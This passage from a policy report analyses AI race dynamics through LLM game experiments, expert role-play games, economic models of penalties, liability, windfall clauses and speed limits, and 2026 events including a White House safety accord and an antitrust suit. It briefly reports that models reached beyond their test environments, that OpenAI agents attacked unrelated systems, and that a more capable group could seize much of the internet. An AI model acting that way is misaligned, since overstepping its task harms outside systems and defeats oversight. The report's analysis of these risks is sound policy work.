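| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often in these races than in its two-player races, but the two sets of races were not matched. Adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit a round with two players but loses 0.2 with five. These races therefore cannot show whether firms become less careful when more of them compete, a question on which Polborn's two models give different answers.

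It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The seven models in the comparison may do much better, but their choices alone are not enough to tell.

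### Experts playing companies and governments

Role-playing games lack controlled conditions but offer more realistic choices and better-informed players. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, each team divides its research effort and chooses two other actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack and can be secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

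In at least 10 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. When all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. In most games, the governments also competed through their companies, by funding or partnering with them. In a large minority, states raced each other directly, which usually required a government to take over a company.

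Many games ended badly. In "quite a few", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI, which roughly corresponds to AGI. Negotiations that began late usually ran out of time. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one team usually broke it. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force. If a team deployed the most advanced AI, a dice roll decided whether it was safe, and the odds were better if the teams had invested in safety research.

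No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. This is surprising because many players already worried about AI risk. But they were playing executives and officials, and may have done what they thought such people would do. The session was also about to end, so a team that waited had no later turns in which to benefit. Cooperation is similarly hardest to sustain in the last round of a repeated game when players know it is the last.

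The games are better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how often it would. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They report most of their findings as general impressions instead of counts, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

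### What carries over to the real race

The tendency to answer a rival's move in kind is the finding most likely to apply outside the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often do the same in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If the leaders of AI companies also behave this way, one company's visible restraint could spread to others, and so could its visible haste. But the tendency was modest among the paid players, and an AI company sees much less of what its rival is doing than those players did.

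The participants' failure to respond to higher risk is harder to apply to companies. If both players always chose Unsafe, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent reduced each player's expected earnings by about 40 pence, which a participant might reasonably ignore. Participants were 28 years old on average and had two minutes for each decision, while a company's leaders have months, advisers, and far more to lose.

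The setback also differed from an AI catastrophe because it hit only the winner. A frightened player could protect itself by holding back and finishing second, but second place would not protect it from a shared catastrophe. On the other hand, people may be more careful when they could ruin someone else, and an experiment without that risk cannot test this.

OpenAI and Anthropic have briefly delayed training, a step similar to the one that no team in the role-playing games would take, though neither company was about to deploy AGI.

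### How to test a shared catastrophe

A new experiment could keep the same race but have a disaster take both players' money. Participants would also need something to lose besides their winnings, such as 50 or 200 units (£1 or £4) earned in an earlier task. The experimenter could then vary the size of the loss without changing the probability of a disaster.

The experiment should also vary whose choices create the risk. In one version, only the winner's choices would affect the risk, which would be 60 percent if the winner always chose Unsafe. In the other, each player who always chose Unsafe would add 30 percentage points to the risk. The table gives expected earnings against a rival who always chooses Unsafe.

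| Earlier earnings at stake | Only the winner adds risk: Safe / Unsafe | Each player adds risk: Safe / Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 / 47 | 39 / 47 |
| 200 | 82 / 107 | 144 / 107 |

If only the winner adds risk, choosing Unsafe earns 25 units more than choosing Safe whatever the stake, because the shared loss cancels out as it does in Tan's model. If each player adds risk, the larger stake makes Safe the better choice. People who follow these incentives would therefore become more careful as the stake rises only in the version where each player adds risk. If people became more careful in both versions, the size of a catastrophe would restrain them more than Tan's theory predicts.

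Some participants should face a computer that they know will always choose Unsafe, so they can't expect restraint in return. Others should face a person and predict that person's choice before each round. The experimenter could then see whether a larger disaster makes people trust each other more or just makes them more afraid.

The experiment would have to be larger than the first. Detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, like the one between the 10 and 60 percent groups, would take roughly 145 people in each group. The four combinations in the table would therefore need nearly 600 people just for the games against the computer. Games between two people would require more, because two people who react to each other provide less independent evidence than two who play separately.

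## Which rules, payments and agreements change the outcome

Governments and companies can change a race by shrinking the prize for coming first, making unsafe speed more expensive, limiting how fast developers go, or changing how many separate developers compete. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* provides one scale for comparing several such measures. The 75 percent risk when its three labs race comes from a hypothetical scenario, so the differences between the rows matter more than the risk levels themselves.

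| Measure in Gan's model | Computing power each lab spends on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the best common pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| The winner gives away two-thirds of the prize | 8% | 49% |
| A common rule delays the finish by at most 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| Each lab counts all the harm it risks to the others | 3% | 33% |
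| The best common rule, with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |
| Every lab publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

### Shrinking the prize

Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI, before they know who will win the race. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a sliding scale in which a company would give away 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of them.

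That is probably too little to slow a race. In Gan's model, the prize is worth three times each lab's ordinary business. The fourth row of the table uses Gan's result for a prize worth only as much as the business, which is what the winner would keep after giving away two-thirds. The scale in *The Windfall Clause* never takes more than half. Sharing the prize among the labs works better than giving it to the public, because it makes losing less painful as well as winning less attractive. Splitting half the prize equally among all three labs would have the same effect as giving two-thirds to charity.

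Companies might willingly sign a windfall clause, even though it means giving up some of their possible winnings, because their rivals then have less reason to be reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous.

The main weakness is enforcement, since Tan's remedy of prize-sharing also depends on holding a very powerful winner to its word. Money is only part of the prize, and a government racing for military superiority would hardly slow down because the winning company had promised to share its profits.

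### Making unsafe speed more expensive

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others. In Tan's model, a penalty on the leader alone affects the decision to deploy first, but the risk of a disaster that ruins everyone does not. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half when labs are made to count all the harm they risk doing to one another.

Liability is weaker in practice because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Suppose an accident would cost the public 5 trillion dollars, and a delay would cut the chance of it from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delay is worth 50 billion dollars to the public. A company worth 1 trillion dollars saves only 10 billion in expected damages, so it will refuse any delay that costs it more than 10 billion.

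A company may also owe nothing if it took reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calling liability vital but not enough by itself. David Sacks, by contrast, wanted product liability to replace government approvals.

Governments can also tax or subsidise computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. For example, suppose performance is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.8, and safety to computing power raised to 0.4. If the price doubles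 and a developer can afford only half as much, performance falls by 43 percent and safety by 24 percent. If the exponents were swapped, safety would fall more than performance.

Subsidies are harder to target well. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, presumably because that developer can then be careful and still stay far ahead. A subsidy to a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps too. But if the developer is only somewhat more concerned, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. A government would therefore need to know how concerned each developer is, and every developer has a reason to exaggerate its concern.

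### When penalties backfire

Han and others also use evolutionary models to study rewards and penalties. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) lists the options. Developers can punish a reckless team themselves, for example by refusing to share knowledge with it, or an institution can do it. Earlier research on cooperation suggested that penalties should be harsher for more serious offences. It also favoured starting with rewards and switching to punishment once enough players cooperate, probably because few players earn rewards at first and few deserve punishment later, so neither takes many resources.

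Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) asked in *To Regulate or Not* when a race needs regulation. In their model, developers can skip precautions to move faster, but doing so risks a setback that wipes out their gains. In one example, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, so the prize matters far more than income along the way.

Two unsafe developers then finish 1.5 times as many races as two safe ones in the same time. They earn more in total than the safe pair as long as setbacks ruin fewer than a third of their races. But a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, so unsafe development spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below 78 percent.

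| Chance of a setback | What developers end up doing | What earns them most in total | Effect of a penalty for unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers total earnings |
| 33–78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises total earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, since developers are already careful |

Regulation does harm in the top row, where a penalty slows down work that was worth its risk. Han and colleagues also found that, under some conditions in long races, developers are too cautious and a regulator should encourage them to take more risks.

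This is a weak argument against regulating AGI, because the total leaves out harm to people outside the race. If the chance of a setback is 20 percent, unsafe development earns 1.2 times as much as safe development. That advantage disappears if each setback also does outsiders harm equal to more than two-thirds of the prize, and a catastrophe would harm them far more than that. In the model, finishing 1.5 times as fast is also worth 1.5 times as much. That makes sense for a series of product races, but a developer can win the race to AGI only once.

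In a later paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues found that rewards for safe developers avoid over-regulation. But rewards can also speed up careful developers, which is a drawback if safety research is struggling to keep up with AI progress in general.

Another option is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and to penalize only those who sign and then break it. Han and colleagues modelled this in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). In a short race, it led to good outcomes at every level of risk, because developers could decline to sign when precautions were not worth taking. But the result depended on someone punishing those who broke the agreement.

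### Limiting speed

Gan calculates how much less effective a speed limit is when only one lab follows it. In the table, one lab limits its capability research to a fixed share of its computing power, and the other two respond as they like.

| Share chosen by the restrained lab | Share chosen by the other two | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three kept to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
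| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit on one lab alone achieves only 27 to 30 percent of what it would achieve if it bound everyone. The other labs slow down a little, probably because they have one fewer serious competitor. A promise by all three labs to slow down would not last without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

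Gan also tests a rule that requires more safety research without limiting speed. If every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of that growth needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

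The labs also respond to the extra safety by going faster. They stop serving customers and put all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. If they had kept that share at 50 percent, Gan's equations imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the improvement. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1 percent.

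The ideal common rule would add 51 months to the takeoff period, and few governments would accept such a delay. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. This rule provides about two-fifths of the ideal rule's benefit with less than a quarter of the delay.

### Fewer frontiers

A government could reduce the number of competitors through mergers, with the mixed results that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Immediate publication would instead keep the companies separate. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make the other labs' systems more dangerous, including those its own survival depended on. In Gan's model, these two effects together slow the labs to the pace that the best common rule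 would set.

That result requires complete and instant publication. If a lab can keep a finding to itself for a few months, it regains a head start and a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out that foreign competitors could read whatever the labs publish. An American government that wants labs to guard their secrets from China is unlikely to make them publish everything. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts write that openness about source code and capabilities might intensify competition, while openness about safety methods is more likely to help.

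### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement so far covers safety checks but not speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control and audit:

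- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

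The accord is voluntary, creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. In the model by Han and colleagues, penalties made voluntary commitments work. Basu reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. The accord's audits could reduce the danger by making labs take safety more seriously. The result for a 25 percent safety share gives an idea of how much that might help, although the accord does not require a particular level of spending.

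The audits could do more if they showed rivals that a lab was keeping to a safe pace. But the auditors report to each company's own board, and the accord neither sets a pace for them to check nor requires the companies to publish the results.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies had made a more ambitious request in July. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not propose a limit or promise to slow down. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, which had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI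 staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and gained more later.

A letter like this can still affect a coordination game, though it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A lab that privately wants to slow down has more reason to act once it knows that its rivals want the same and that they know its own preference.

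Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for urgency: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

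In November he turned this into a proposal for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its five parts.

| Proposed rule | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | What regulators know about the danger |
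| Mandatory testing, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Whether a dangerous model can go ahead |
| Evaluators with roughly the access of employees | How soon someone notices a violation |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors | How fast AI can improve itself |
| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | The speed of the whole race |

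Gan's paper estimates the effect of something similar to the power to block models. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but both figures are the group's own judgements.

One advantage of the waiting period is that it matters most when AI speeds up research the most. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its old one. The table shows how long the lab needs if a new model makes that work faster, but the lab has to keep using the old one until the wait is over.

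| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 128 days |
| 5 times | 36 days | 47 days | 96 days |
| 20 times | 9 days | 22 days | 80 days |

Anthropic's 14 days would hardly affect a lab whose new model only doubles its speed. A 75-day wait would prevent a lab from producing a new generation of models every few days, even with extremely capable AI researchers. But a lab could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much stronger model. Evaluators inside the company would have to watch for this.

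Legislators would also have to decide what an industry-wide limit should apply to. Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, which an inspector could check against a company's records. A limit on capability itself would target the danger more directly, but labs could deliberately score low on capability tests.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could take away a good part of a company's lead and still make little difference to when the industry reaches a dangerous level, which is what Lifland's estimate of two or three days measures. Gan's figures for one restrained lab show the same pattern.

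A law would avoid that problem, but one may not be enacted. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might be willing to cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

### Protection for incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that keep competitors out. The Trump administration dismissed the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to block competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when commercial pressure made the race dangerous.

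Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. If evaluators and tests cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's current rate, would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20 percent. Amodei answers that his rules would apply only to frontier AI companies. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the evaluators.

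If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, but if a limit applies only to the most capable models, followers can catch up until they reach the limit too. Leaders who support the second kind of limit are therefore giving up a valuable advantage, which makes it easier to believe that safety is their motive.

### Restraint or collusion

Competition law is an obstacle to any agreement between the labs. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying US subscribers, claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They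 cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began months earlier.

The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", which is how players escape a prisoner's dilemma, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Companies that fix prices are also escaping a prisoner's dilemma, since each would otherwise undercut the rest, and the law forbids price fixing because customers end up paying more. The game has the same structure in both cases but a different effect on everyone else, so the case for an agreement to slow down depends on evidence that racing endangers the public.

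Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. But Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

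Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But a lab that will slow down only if its rivals do could sincerely want both, since either a law or an agreement might bind them all.

The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. American courts can already weigh the benefits of some research ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition. Sharing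 safety methods is easier to defend on these grounds than agreeing to delay better products, but only the delay slows the race.

Whether a slowdown would harm subscribers is also less clear than the plaintiffs suggest. Subscribers would wait longer for better models, but labs that did less capability research could use more of their computing power to serve customers. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

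The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or a regulator for rules on AI. If Congress set the pace by law, the labs could slow down together without making an agreement among themselves.
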